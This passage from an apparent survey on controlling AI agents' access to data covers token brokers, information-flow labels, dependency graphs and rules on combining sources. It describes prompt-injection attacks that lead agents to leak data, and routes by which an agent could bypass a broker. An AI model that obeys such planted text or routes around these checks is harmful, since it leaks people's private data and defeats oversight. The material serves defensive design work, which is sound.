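|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credential tied to its holder | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
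| Short lifetime | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Automatic key rotation | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Prompt revocation | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Complete, tamper-evident audit | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Enforcement outside the model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Tokens whose authority can only be narrowed work well with identities tied to a key, because each meets requirements that the other doesn't. None of the nine standards fully provides revocation or audit. The ratings are based on a reading of the specifications, and some are debatable. In a separate comparison of agent frameworks, Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP as having partial key rotation and revocation but no audit, the reverse of the table's ratings on all three.

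Their broker is about 160 lines of Python. It uses HMAC-signed tokens in the style of macaroons, but a sub-agent's token must come from the broker, which ties it to that sub-agent's workload identity. Only the named holder can delegate the token further. The broker decides on each tool call without a language model, by checking the token's signature, revocation status, holder's identity and restrictions.

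For comparison, they built a system that gives every agent the same broad bearer token and relies on the model to decide what it should do. All four attacks succeeded against this system, but the broker blocked them. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using a token whose parent had been revoked, and it accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In a further test, as they expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use the victim's stolen token. The design therefore depends on the platform's identity check.

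They then measured how many actions a compromised sub-agent could reach in 2,000 randomly generated delegation scenarios, in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. With the shared bearer token, it could reach all 8,100. With the broker, it could reach only the actions in its task, an average of 1.5. Larger tasks would have raised that average, so the more useful result is that the sub-agent's reach matched its task however many other actions existed. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and each token exchange about 5.4. These timings exclude the network, but they suggest that the checks add almost nothing to a model's response time.

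Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles. They have not released the test broker, so others cannot rerun the experiments. They also did not connect it to a live model or an existing agent framework.

The tests also don't cover combinations, because the broker judges each action separately. If Ben's grant includes the calendar, the notes and a message to Ana, the broker will allow all three, and the tests would not count a summary that reveals someone's illness as a failure. Planted text could even tell the agent to include the diagnosis, and the broker would allow the message because sending Ana a summary is within the grant. The measurements support the claim that a broker can hold an agent to its task grant, but limiting what the agent infers or discloses within that grant requires other controls.

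### Closing the paths around the broker

A broker controls only the requests that pass through it. Complete mediation is the long-standing security principle that a system must check every access, and Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by placing a check at each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. The principle fails if the agent can reach the data another way. For example, it might run code that opens its own network connection, or find an old key in a configuration file. NIST warns that agents running on a person's own computer under that person's account can impersonate the user and have the same broad access.

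Such a route would also keep the broker from detecting combinations. If Ben's agent read the occupational-health notes through his browser session and the calendar through the broker, the broker's record would show only the calendar, so the broker would not stop the summary and ask Hana.

Silverlock therefore enforces the task grant at two points. The host blocks tool calls that the grant does not include, and network controls block connections to destinations that the task does not need, including connections from any programs the agent starts. In one example, an agent reconciling a company's accounts finds planted instructions to attach the account history to a support case. The host rejects the support call because the task lost permission for that call when it received protected data. The network controls separately block a direct connection to the same destination.

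Network controls can usually identify the destination of encrypted traffic but not its contents, so they may not distinguish a permitted message from a harmful one sent to the same service. They also don't cover a remote tool server's own connections. Cloudflare sells network controls, and its post gives a design and an example but no measurements. Even so, a second enforcement point is needed because a check on tool calls cannot stop traffic that never becomes a tool call. The safest arrangement for Ben's company is for the notes server to accept agents' requests only from the broker and for the agent's machine to hold no other credentials for that server.

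### Refusing when something fails

The broker's parts will sometimes fail, and the safe response is to refuse access, which engineers call failing closed. Tallam reports on a production platform that did the opposite. Users worked in shared workspaces, and a gateway was supposed to limit each session to one workspace. When the gateway could not attach a session to its workspace, it fell back to the user's general login. The user was still signed in, so requests kept working, but they could now reach resources outside the workspace, even though nobody had attacked the system.

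A broker could make the same mistake with Ben's request. If it used his ordinary login instead of attaching the task grant, the agent would gain access to the notes for all four teams. The calendar and the summary would still arrive, so Ben would have no reason to suspect a fault.

A related fault on Tallam's platform made the problem harder to notice. The service for entering a workspace reported success even when the attachment had failed, so the audit record showed a restriction that did not exist. The engineers fixed both faults by making the entry or request fail whenever the attachment fails. Tallam's three cases, including the unverified container images, all come from one system, and Tallam acknowledges that they do not prove the general theory. They do show that competent engineers can introduce such a fallback while trying to keep a service running.

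The AWS example handles a similar failure safely. If an administrator forgets to allow the department label on temporary credentials, the token service drops the label without warning. The database policy then denies access because it requires a matching label. A broker can work the same way if each source refuses requests that lack evidence of the task grant. The drawback is that an outage in the broker or its policy service will stop every agent that depends on it.

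## How the broker detects that sources are being combined

Ben's agent has read the leave calendar through the broker and now requests the occupational-health notes. The task grant allows both reads, so none of the controls in the previous section would stop it. The broker has to detect when data from two or more sources is combined in a single query, model context or output. It can check at each of these points, and the choice affects how early it can act and how many false alarms it raises.

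### Three places to look

A joint query is the easiest combination to detect. If the calendar and the notes were tables in one database, the agent could match them by employee number in a single query. That query would name both tables and the columns to return, so the broker could recognise the combination before any data moved. Lahjouji and Colaco consider query construction an important place for controls because nobody reviews the queries an agent builds. But many combinations involve no joint query. Ben's sources, for example, run on separate servers, and the agent sends each an ordinary request about one team.

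A check on the second read covers that case. The broker has a record that the model's context already holds calendar data, so it can pause the request for the notes before they reach the model. It will sometimes pause unnecessarily, because an agent may read two sources for unrelated parts of a task. It also misses data that reached the context without passing through the broker, such as a paragraph that Ben copied from the notes into his message.

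The broker can also wait until the agent tries to send something, then check whether the content comes from both sources. At that point it has the exact text and the recipient. But the model has already read both sources, which is too late if Hana objects to anyone joining them at all. The text may also reveal data without repeating it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone asks an agent to clean up a list of true and invented records. The agent refuses to delete the true ones and so reveals which they are. Lahjouji and Colaco want monitors on tool arguments, memory writes and messages between agents as well as on the final answer, because a substantial share of leaks occurs where the user never looks.

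Some designs allow an even earlier check. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the model write a complete plan before it runs any tool. Software then traces how data would move through the plan and rejects the plan if a flow breaks the rules. In Ben's case, the plan would show both sources feeding one summary, so the broker could ask Hana before the agent opened either. The drawback is that the agent cannot revise its plan after seeing the data.

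When an agent plans as it goes, the broker needs to check both its read of a second source and its output. Checking the read can prevent an unwanted combination, and checking the output controls who receives the result.

### A list of sources

The simplest detection method is for the broker to keep a list for each task, adding each source when the agent reads it. The list for Ben's task ends up with the leave calendar and the occupational-health notes. Ordinary software keeps the list, so planted text cannot alter it. However, the list doesn't show where the data went. Once both sources are on it, the broker has to treat everything the agent produces as drawn from both, including a reply to Chi about her remaining leave.

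Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, keeps a finer list, which records each protected record the agent has touched. It intercepts every attempt to write or share something, and a separate model that doesn't see the agent's conversation compares the proposed output with those records. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of protected items. It completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. The comparison still relies on a model's judgement, but the agent cannot skip it. The tests measured leaks of individual items, but not of conclusions that need two sources.

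### Labels and how they join

Information-flow control is a branch of security that attaches labels to data, passes them on to whatever a program derives from the data, and checks them before anything leaves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data with the set of people who may read it. When a program derives z from x and y, the label of z is the join of their labels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write this as

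ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The join, ⊔, is the least restrictive label that still respects both originals. For sets of readers it is the intersection, because only someone who may read both sources should read what comes from them. The leave calendar has the label {Ana, Ben, Chi} and the occupational-health notes have {Ben, Hana}, so the label of the summary is

{Ana, Ben, Chi} ∩ {Ben, Hana} = {Ben}

Before the agent sends the summary, the broker checks that every recipient is allowed to read all of its sources. Ana is not, so the broker stops the message. Hana owns the notes, but she may not read the summary either, because it also draws on the calendar, which she is not allowed to read.

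### What reader labels leave out

The label {Ben} prevents the agent from showing the summary to Ana, but it lets the agent show Ben anything derived from the two sources, which may be more sensitive than either source. Suppose Ben asks for a ranking of the team by likely sick leave next year. Neither source contains such a ranking, and someone could misuse it when deciding whom to promote. The check still allows the agent to show Ben the ranking because its label is {Ben}.

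The same weakness appears with public data. Tallam cites a 2026 experiment by Li in which agents linked anonymised interviews to particular people through web searches that were each permitted. Anyone may read a public web page, so combining one with an interview produces a result with the same permitted readers as the interview, even though the result identifies the speaker.

The broker therefore needs a separate combination rule about sets of sources, and the label has to carry the information that the rule uses. One option is a label with two parts, the permitted readers R and the contributing sources S, which join as

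(R₁, S₁) ⊔ (R₂, S₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, S₁ ∪ S₂)

As data accumulates, the set of readers can only shrink and the set of sources can only grow. The ranking's label would name both sources, so the broker could look up the rule for that pair even though Ben is allowed to read each of them. Costa and colleagues already use a union similarly to record everyone who could have written to a piece of data. Their framework accepts any labels that have a suitable order and join, so it could handle labels that record both readers and sources, but they did not test a label that records sources.

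### How FIDES labels and checks

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent system based on these labels. Code around each tool labels either the whole result or single fields, such as the body of an email. Each label has a confidentiality part, which lists the permitted readers, and an integrity part, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The system also keeps a label for the model's context and combines it with the label of each new message. When the model proposes a tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy and blocks any call that breaks the policy.

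The two main policies cover integrity and confidentiality. The integrity policy lets an agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The confidentiality policy lets the agent send data only to people who may read it, which keeps Ben's summary from Ana.

Kolluri and colleagues, whose system builds on FIDES, let an agent send data that satisfies either the integrity policy or the confidentiality policy. This rule makes sense as a defence against planted instructions, because a message that no outsider influenced is probably one the user wanted. But it would not protect the health notes if the company labels both sources as trusted, because Ben's summary would satisfy the integrity policy and go to Ana. A broker meant to control how data is combined has to enforce the confidentiality policy in every case.

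Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. Without policy checks, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against a simple agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against any of the agents. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so the result depends partly on how the researchers assigned them. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks in advance.

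### Why labels spread too far

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow which variables feed into a result, but it can't do the same inside a language model, because any word of the input may influence any word of the output. The model also paraphrases and merges what it reads, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can get lost in the process. To be safe, FIDES treats every output as depending on every input and gives the model's output the joined label of its whole context.

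The context's label can only become more restrictive as the agent reads. After Ben's agent opens the health notes, its context has the label {Ben}. If Ben then asks it to invite Ana to a budget meeting, the invitation inherits that label. The broker blocks the invitation even though it contains nothing about health. Researchers call this label creep.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to study how far system design can reduce label creep. They varied the number of agents, the connections between them and each agent's tools. Some features of the layout had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the loss of usefulness, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of agents and the allocation of tools also had a substantial effect. A company might therefore give the health-notes tool to an agent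 that does little else, so that fewer contexts take on the notes' label.

### Keeping data in variables

FIDES reduces label creep by hiding data from the planner, the model that plans the task. If a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the system stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. When a task requires reading the text, for example to summarise it, the planner sends the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools and cannot take actions. The system stores the answer in a new variable, whose label combines the labels of the context and all the variables used.

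In Ben's task, the planner would see the calendar but only a name in place of the notes. Its context would keep the label {Ana, Ben, Chi}, so the budget invitation could go to Ana. The summary would be stored in a variable labelled {Ben}, and the broker would still stop it. This arrangement also makes the combination easier to detect, because the request to the quarantined model lists the data it will use, much as a joint database query does. The broker can check that request instead of inferring what the planner did with its context.

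The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Setting | Simple agent, no checks (%) | Simple agent, checks (%) | FIDES, checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Variables recovered part of the loss in three settings. In the travel tasks, the simple agent rarely broke a policy, while FIDES did poorly because GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, so a current planner would probably lose less. But these tests hid data only because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential, so they do not measure how much hiding the health notes would reduce the agent's performance.

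Sometimes the planner needs information from hidden data before it can continue. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, and a policy can treat such an answer more leniently because it carries little information. This works well against planted instructions, which can't fit in one bit. It is riskier for health data, because a "yes" may be enough to reveal a colleague's illness to Ana.

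FIDES tracks data that passes directly into a result, but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choices. If the agent looks up the rules on long-term sick pay only after opening the notes, anyone who can see the look-up learns something about the notes' contents. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block most useful work after the agent reads anything confidential.

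Declassification means lowering a label so that more people may read the data. Kolluri and colleagues have their agent ask a person to approve a single tool call. They decided against letting it request declassification for whole pieces of data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. The same reasoning supports asking Hana about one summary for Ana rather than about the notes in general.

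### A graph of what depended on what

A label records the restrictions on a piece of data but not the steps that produced it. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a system that records those steps in a dependency graph. PCAS adds a node for each message, tool call and tool result, and draws an arrow from each event to the events that depended on it. When an agent proposes an action, PCAS follows the arrows backwards to collect everything that led to it. It then checks this history against written rules and either allows the action or blocks it with an explanation.

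The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language that can follow chains of dependencies of any length. If the summary depends on a draft and the draft depends on the notes, the summary depends on the notes. A rule for Ben's company could block any message whose history includes both a calendar read and a health-notes read, unless the history also includes Hana's approval. The rule would not affect a reply to Chi that a separate agent wrote from the calendar alone, because that reply would have no health data in its history. A single list of sources for the whole task would not show which of the two messages used the health notes.

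One of the PCAS experiments tested a rule of this kind, which blocked external email whenever the history included both untrusted and sensitive data. An agent read a file containing planted instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The rule stopped the leak in all five trials and let a harmless internal report through each time. An agent with only a written instruction not to leak sent the plans in all five. The sample is tiny and includes only one model, GPT-4.1-mini, but the experiment shows that a monitor can enforce a condition on two kinds of data at once.

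The best-known PCAS result comes from six airline and retail tasks that Palumbo and colleagues ran with rules on matters such as refunds, baggage and payment methods. Three models each attempted every task five times with PCAS and five times without, for a total of 90 trials in each condition. Policy compliance, measured as the share of trials passed, was 48 per cent without PCAS and 93 per cent with it. No action in the PCAS trials broke a rule, and the six failures came from mistakes such as leaving a passenger off a booking. These results support enforcing rules outside the model, but they don't measure how well PCAS detects that data is being combined.

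The graph is also less precise than it looks. According to a later version of the work, which renames the system FORGE, each model response receives an arrow from every message in the model's input history. If one agent reads both sources into one context, the graph marks everything the agent writes afterwards as dependent on both, just as labels would. The graph helps when different agents or contexts handle different data.

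Timing can cause errors too. If an agent requests the calendar and the notes at the same moment, a broker that decides on one request before recording the other will miss the combination. FORGE delays each decision until the graph includes the history of the action. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that events can still be missing if a single operation starts several tasks at once.

### Finer tracking inside the model

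To reduce label creep within a single context, a tracker has to estimate which inputs influenced an output. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating information from different sources inside a model as an open research challenge. Several 2026 systems attempt it.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates, in bits, how much information flows from one passage of the input into a model's output. It does this by slightly changing the numbers that represent the passage and measuring how far the model's predictions move. In the paper's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV and an HR agent obeys it. The hidden instruction contributed 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's own criteria. A computer-checked proof shows that, under certain conditions, the estimate does not understate the true flow, but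 the proof covers only small changes around one particular prompt. In tests, GIF found almost all the harmful flows. The method needs access to a model's internals, but estimates from a small open model carried over to models up to 200 times larger. A broker could use it to test whether the budget invitation drew on the health notes. Choosing a safe threshold would be difficult, since even a very small flow can disclose an illness.

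*Sightline* (2026) measures the trade-off between precision and missed flows. With a Qwen3-8B agent, it removed 50.0 per cent of the unnecessary labels that cautious joining had attached, but missed a real flow in 3.9 per cent of episodes. For a broker, each miss could be a combination that nobody is told about, so a company might accept that rate for routine data but keep the cautious join for health records.

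The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) classifies the tracker NeuroTaint as finer-grained than FIDES. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares the two on 400 scenarios, and the table shows four groups of these scenarios.

| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data arrives in several fragments: flows found | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Data influences a choice: flows found | 40 | 37 | 17 |
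| Data does not spread: false alarms | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Several sources or overlapping topics, no flow: false alarms | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint did much better in the first three groups, but it raised a false alarm in every scenario in the last one. That group is small, but it most resembles Ben's task, where two sources describe the same people and dates. A tracker that relies on content similarity may not reliably identify which source a sentence came from.

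*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) adds probabilities to a graph similar to the one in PCAS. When the agent is about to send a result across a trust boundary, the monitor can then estimate how likely that result is to be sensitive. This estimate could help a broker rank uncertain cases, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Memory, files and scripts

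All these methods can fail when data outlives the task. Suppose Ben's agent reads the health notes on Monday and saves "one long illness since March" to its memory. On Thursday, it reads the calendar for a new task and retrieves that phrase. A list of sources that restarts with each task would contain only the calendar and the memory, so the broker would not recognise the health data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that without mandatory labels on memory, leaks between sessions become the default.

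SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later task uses the result. The planner sees only a description of what the memory holds. Girrens and Wang report that later tasks retrieved an available result 89.9 per cent of the time with label checks on, compared with 95.4 per cent with them off, so labelled memory remained usable. However, the checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. Most of that loss came from rules against acting on untrusted data, and a broker concerned only with confidentiality could relax those rules.

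An agent can write a short program that matches two files and saves the result without ever showing their contents to the model, so a check on the model's context would miss the combination. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a command shell that monitors which files and network addresses a program opens. The shell combines their labels with the agent's own and attaches the result to everything the program writes. It stores labels with the files, so they persist into later sessions. If the monitor fails to record a file access, the shell treats the program as if it could have read any file and applies the most restrictive label.

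The shell is cautious by design. It counts a file as read even if the program only opens it, gives the whole file one label, and ignores the order of reads and writes within a command. If a program writes a harmless report and then opens the health notes, the shell therefore gives the report the notes' label.

Labels on memory also have to be updated when permissions change. If Hana withdraws Ben's access to the notes, the saved sentence should become unavailable too. Lahjouji and Colaco note that an agent would have to remove or restrict such data in caches and derived results as well as in the original store.

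### Work split among agents

Ben's agent could give the calendar to one sub-agent and the notes to another, and then merge their replies. If the broker keeps a separate list for each agent, each list holds only one source, and the broker doesn't detect that they were combined. The broker has to pass labels along with messages between agents or keep one dependency graph for the whole task, as PCAS does.

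Limiting what each agent may reveal is not enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines a chain of agents, each with its own sensitive data. It expresses a limit on agent i as

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

where I measures how much the agent's output Oᵢ reveals about its sensitive data Sᵢ, and εᵢ is the permitted amount. Its analysis shows that the chain as a whole can leak much more even when every agent respects its limit, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced.

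### A person who joins two answers

The hardest combination to detect is one that the recipient makes, as Ana could by comparing Ben's summary with the calendar. This can happen even when the owner has agreed to release the data. Suppose Hana lets managers see the number of long illnesses in each team, and Ben's agent tells Ana that her team has had one. Ana can again use the calendar to work out whose illness it is. The broker finds nothing wrong in the list, the labels or the graph, because the agent read only the health notes for this task and the figure's label has included Ana since Hana released it.

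*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its method keeps a summary of the private information each person or agent has already received, and checks that summary before the next step. The 144 cases in its benchmark all involve several agents, but a broker could keep the same kind of record for Ana and notice when a new answer completes an old one. The record would have to last longer than one task, and it would itself be sensitive because it would show who knows what.

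The record covers only the channels that the system monitors, so it misses what Ana reads when she opens the calendar directly. The broker could allow for this by assuming that she already knows everything she has permission to read. It would then treat the illness figure as combined with the calendar from the start, but it would also raise more false alarms. It would still miss what Ana learns elsewhere, for example from a colleague who mentions a hospital visit.

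## Which combinations need approval

When the broker detects that Ben's agent is about to combine the leave calendar with the occupational-health notes, it looks up a combination rule to decide whether to intervene. Each rule covers a set of sources or data categories and specifies whether an agent may join them, may not join them, or needs someone's approval first.

### Writing a rule

A rule for Ben's company might look like this:

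```
RULE absence-and-health
WHEN a task combines attendance data with health data

REFUSE IF   any recipient is outside the company
        OR  the output ranks or scores employees

ALLOW IF    every recipient may read both sources
        AND the purpose is managing absence

OTHERWISE ASK
```

The broker checks the outcomes from top to bottom and stops at the first one whose conditions hold. If Ben wants a briefing on the absences for himself, the broker allows it because he is the only recipient and has access to both sources. It refuses a ranking of the team by likely sick leave, even though Ben has access to all the data the ranking would use. The summary for Ana goes to a colleague and ranks nobody, but Ana doesn't have access to the notes, so the broker asks for approval.

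Because the refusals come first, no permission lower down can override them. When rules conflict, the broker can likewise apply the strictest outcome. AWS does this in Clean Rooms, its service for analysing data from several owners together. If one owner requires every row of results to cover at least 100 distinct identifiers and another requires 150, a query on both tables must meet the 150 minimum.

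The broker should request approval when it can't determine whether a condition holds, for example because the company directory doesn't list a recipient. Treating "unknown" as "no" could skip a refusal that applies. The company also needs a default for combinations that no rule mentions. Allowing them all would permit any combination the rule's writers overlooked, while requiring approval for them all would generate too many requests. A compromise is to require approval only when at least one source has a sensitive label.

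### Too many combinations to list

A company with 20 sources has 190 pairs of sources. It has 2²⁰ − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555 sets of two or more, which is too many for anyone to write a rule for each, and each new source roughly doubles that number.

A rule about a pair applies to every larger set that contains the pair, so a single rule about the calendar and the notes covers 262,144 of those sets. Pair rules do not help with data that becomes sensitive only when three or more sources are combined. In the expense-report example from TOP-Bench, the agent inferred the job search from four sources, and few people would think to write a rule for those four.

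Rules about categories of data shorten the list. If the company sorts its 20 sources into five categories, it has only 10 pairs of categories to consider, or 26 combinations if it includes larger sets. A new source takes on the rules of its category. Snowflake's *Tag-based join policies* describes this approach on a commercial data platform, where an administrator creates a policy on joining tables, attaches it to a tag, and puts the tag on the tables. But categories are coarse. "Health data" might include both flu-vaccination dates and psychiatric reports, and a single mailbox can hold data from every category.

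A rule can also depend on purpose, as the one above does. In Wei and Xiong's model of access control, a task grant can include obligations, which are facts such as "review approved" that must be true before anything is released. The broker should take the purpose from Ben or the task template, because planted text could change the purpose the agent reports.

Minimum group sizes are meant to prevent results that describe only a few people. AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds* describes a setting that lets an owner choose a minimum of between 2 and 100,000 people and suppresses results about smaller groups. LiveRamp helps businesses match customer data, and an example in its *set dataset analysis rules* requires at least 50 distinct people and 50 distinct households. These minimums suit counts and averages but are hard to apply to a written summary, which has no rows to count. A questioner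 can also sometimes get round them, as in the payroll example.

### Rules that depend on earlier reads

Another way to shorten the list is to group sources into conflict classes and let each person read only one source from each class. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gave a mathematical form to financial firms' existing rule that an analyst who knows one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitors.

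The model treats each file as an object. All the objects about one company form its dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. The system also keeps a table, N, with a row for each user and a column for each object, and marks a cell when that user reads that object. A user may read object r only if, for every object c that the user has already read,

x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r)

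where x is an object's conflict class and y is its company dataset. The new object must therefore belong to a different conflict class or to a dataset that the user has already opened.

A new analyst can open any dataset. If she starts with Oil Company A, she can still open Bank A, which is in another class, but the system refuses her Oil Company B. If she had started with Oil Company B, it would have refused her Oil Company A instead. Brewer and Nash prove that nobody can end up with more than one dataset from a class. Covering a class of five car companies therefore takes at least five analysts, and if all five also choose Oil Company A, none of them can open Oil Company B.

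The model's second rule lets users write to a dataset only if they cannot read confidential data from any other dataset, so anyone who has read two datasets can write to neither. Suppose one analyst reads about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another reads about Oil Company B and Bank A. Without this rule, the first could copy Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, and the second could then read about both oil companies. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, points out how little writing the rule allows and proposes conflict classes that change as data moves. Under the original rule, Ben's agent could not write its summary anywhere after reading both sources.

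The model exempts sanitised data, which no longer reveals the company it came from. Brewer and Nash assume that data can be sanitised, but they note that there must be enough of it to stop anyone tracing its source. Ben's summary would not qualify, because it covers only one team and Ana could use the calendar to trace its source.

A broker needs to change two further features: each dataset belongs to a single class, and every pair within a class conflicts. For example, the health notes might conflict with both the calendar and the performance reviews, while the calendar and the reviews are harmless together. Putting all three in one class would forbid combining the calendar with the reviews, so a broker should store conflicts as a list of pairs or larger sets.

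The other feature is that the reading history belongs to the person. Brewer and Nash insist on this because a user could otherwise read two competitors' data by using a different program for each. Sandhu later argued that the model is too restrictive for practical use because it treats people and the programs acting for them as the same thing. A broker can instead keep a separate history for each agent's context, provided that it merges the histories whenever agents exchange data.

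### Asking instead of refusing

The table shows how requests within a conflict class are handled when the model's rule triggers a request for approval instead of a refusal. It follows one analyst's requests, with a third oil company added.

| Request, in order | Original model | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | Allow | Allow |
| Bank A | Allow | Allow |
| Oil Company B | Refuse | Ask (the approver agrees) |
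| Oil Company C | Refuse | Ask again |

The broker requests approval again for Oil Company C because the approver agreed to combine data from two oil companies, and adding a third creates a new combination. The system therefore needs to record approvals as well as reads, and each approval has to list the exact set of sources it covers.

Asking for approval instead of blocking access makes mistakes easier to repair. In the original model, an agent that opened the wrong company's file first would lose access to the one it needed, and an attacker could cause this deliberately by planting text. Brewer and Nash also consider whether a colleague can take over a client when an analyst falls ill, which depends on what the colleague has already read. A broker could show that history to the approver.

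The proof no longer applies once someone can approve a second dataset from a class, because the protection then depends on that person's judgement. Besides controlling reading, the wall kept each company's confidential data inside its own dataset. After an approval, the agent holds both datasets and anything it writes may draw on both, so the approval also has to limit the output and who receives it.

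Some combinations should stay forbidden even if someone approves them. Brewer and Nash note that the UK Stock Exchange's requirements for Chinese walls had the force of law, and that a firm could cite its compliance as a defence. A manager's approval could not have replaced that compliance. The rule for Ben's company therefore needs "refuse" as a possible outcome, as well as "ask".

### How data platforms restrict joins

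Commercial data platforms already enforce rules about combining tables, mostly for companies that want to compare customer lists without handing them over. They do this in clean rooms, which are shared environments where each owner controls which analyses may use its data. In AWS Clean Rooms, an owner can choose a rule that permits only statistics such as counts and averages, one that permits lists of the records that several tables share, or one that permits only queries the owner has approved. AWS's *Aggregation analysis rule* lets the owner name the columns that others may use to match rows, and blocks joins on any other column.

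The approved queries come closest to approving a combination. Someone writes the query in advance as a template, and each owner reviews it. If a template uses two owners' tables and only one owner has allowed it, nobody can run it. This would work well for a report that Ben needs every month, because Hana could approve the query once, but it works badly for an agent that keeps writing new queries, since each one would have to wait for review.

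Snowflake uses "join policy" for two different controls. According to Snowflake's *CREATE JOIN POLICY*, an ordinary join policy can require a join, so that a query on the table returns nothing unless it joins the table to another. The owner can also limit which columns a query may join on, and in an example from Snowflake's *Join policies*, a query that joins on any other column fails with an error. In a Snowflake clean room, a join policy lists the columns that any template may join on. The template has to apply the policy itself, so Snowflake advises owners to check that it does.

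Immuta, which sells data access controls, prevents matching between sources by replacing values such as employee numbers with hashes. A hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, so Immuta adds a different secret value, called a salt, for each source. The same employee then has a different code in each source, and the rows no longer match. According to Immuta's *low row access overview*, sources in the same project can share a salt, which makes joins possible there. This ties a combination to a piece of work, although project owners cannot confine these joins to a single project in the operating mode that the page describes.

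Clean room providers differ in what they allow when an owner configures nothing. AWS blocks all queries on a table without a rule. Snowflake's *Understanding clean room table policies* says that every column is open to joins without a join policy, and LiveRamp also permits joins on every column until the owner changes the setting. A broker for sensitive data should follow AWS, so that a forgotten rule leads to complaints about blocked queries instead of a data leak.

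All these controls act inside a database engine, which matches rows by comparing columns. A language model can link records without a shared column, for example by inferring that "away since March" in one source and "long illness, began in March" in another describe the same person. Join policies therefore cover only the join queries that an agent sends to a database, and the broker has to apply its own rules to data that appears together in the model's context.

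### Whether any agent product asks

No published agent product or standard appears to require a person's approval when an agent combines sources, though several come close. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, with three possible decisions for each action. Its rules depend on the type of action, the file path, the command and the destination, among other things, but not on what the agent has already read.

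One rule in Lexega's *Examples* looks more like a combination rule. It names two database tables and blocks changes to how a query joins them unless someone grants an exception. But the tool reviews database code before deployment, so it would not cover a query that an agent writes during a task.

The OpenID Foundation's working draft on approvals covers approval in general. XACML, an older standard for access rules, can attach obligations to a decision, but Tallam notes that it evaluates them separately for each access and so cannot apply them to a whole workflow. Tallam lists seven requirements for authorising agents, including that a system can express which combinations it permits and enforce this before returning a result. No framework in Tallam's survey meets all seven.

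The research system Sentinel makes decisions closest to those of a just-in-time broker. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives it three outcomes: allow, block and clarify, which means asking the user. Sentinel also tracks what the agent has read. In one case, an agent reads an overview written for partners and then a confidential financial report, and tries to email a combined summary to someone outside the company. Sentinel allows both reads but blocks the email without asking the user. It asks only about other matters, such as two contacts with the same name or the deletion of an important email thread.

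### Facts missing from the request

Wu and Gong built Sentinel to study requests that look proper but break a policy because of facts the agent cannot see. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of its three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a staffing document that HR has put there temporarily and restricted to HR and managers. The file and folder names don't show this, and the user has forgotten or never knew.

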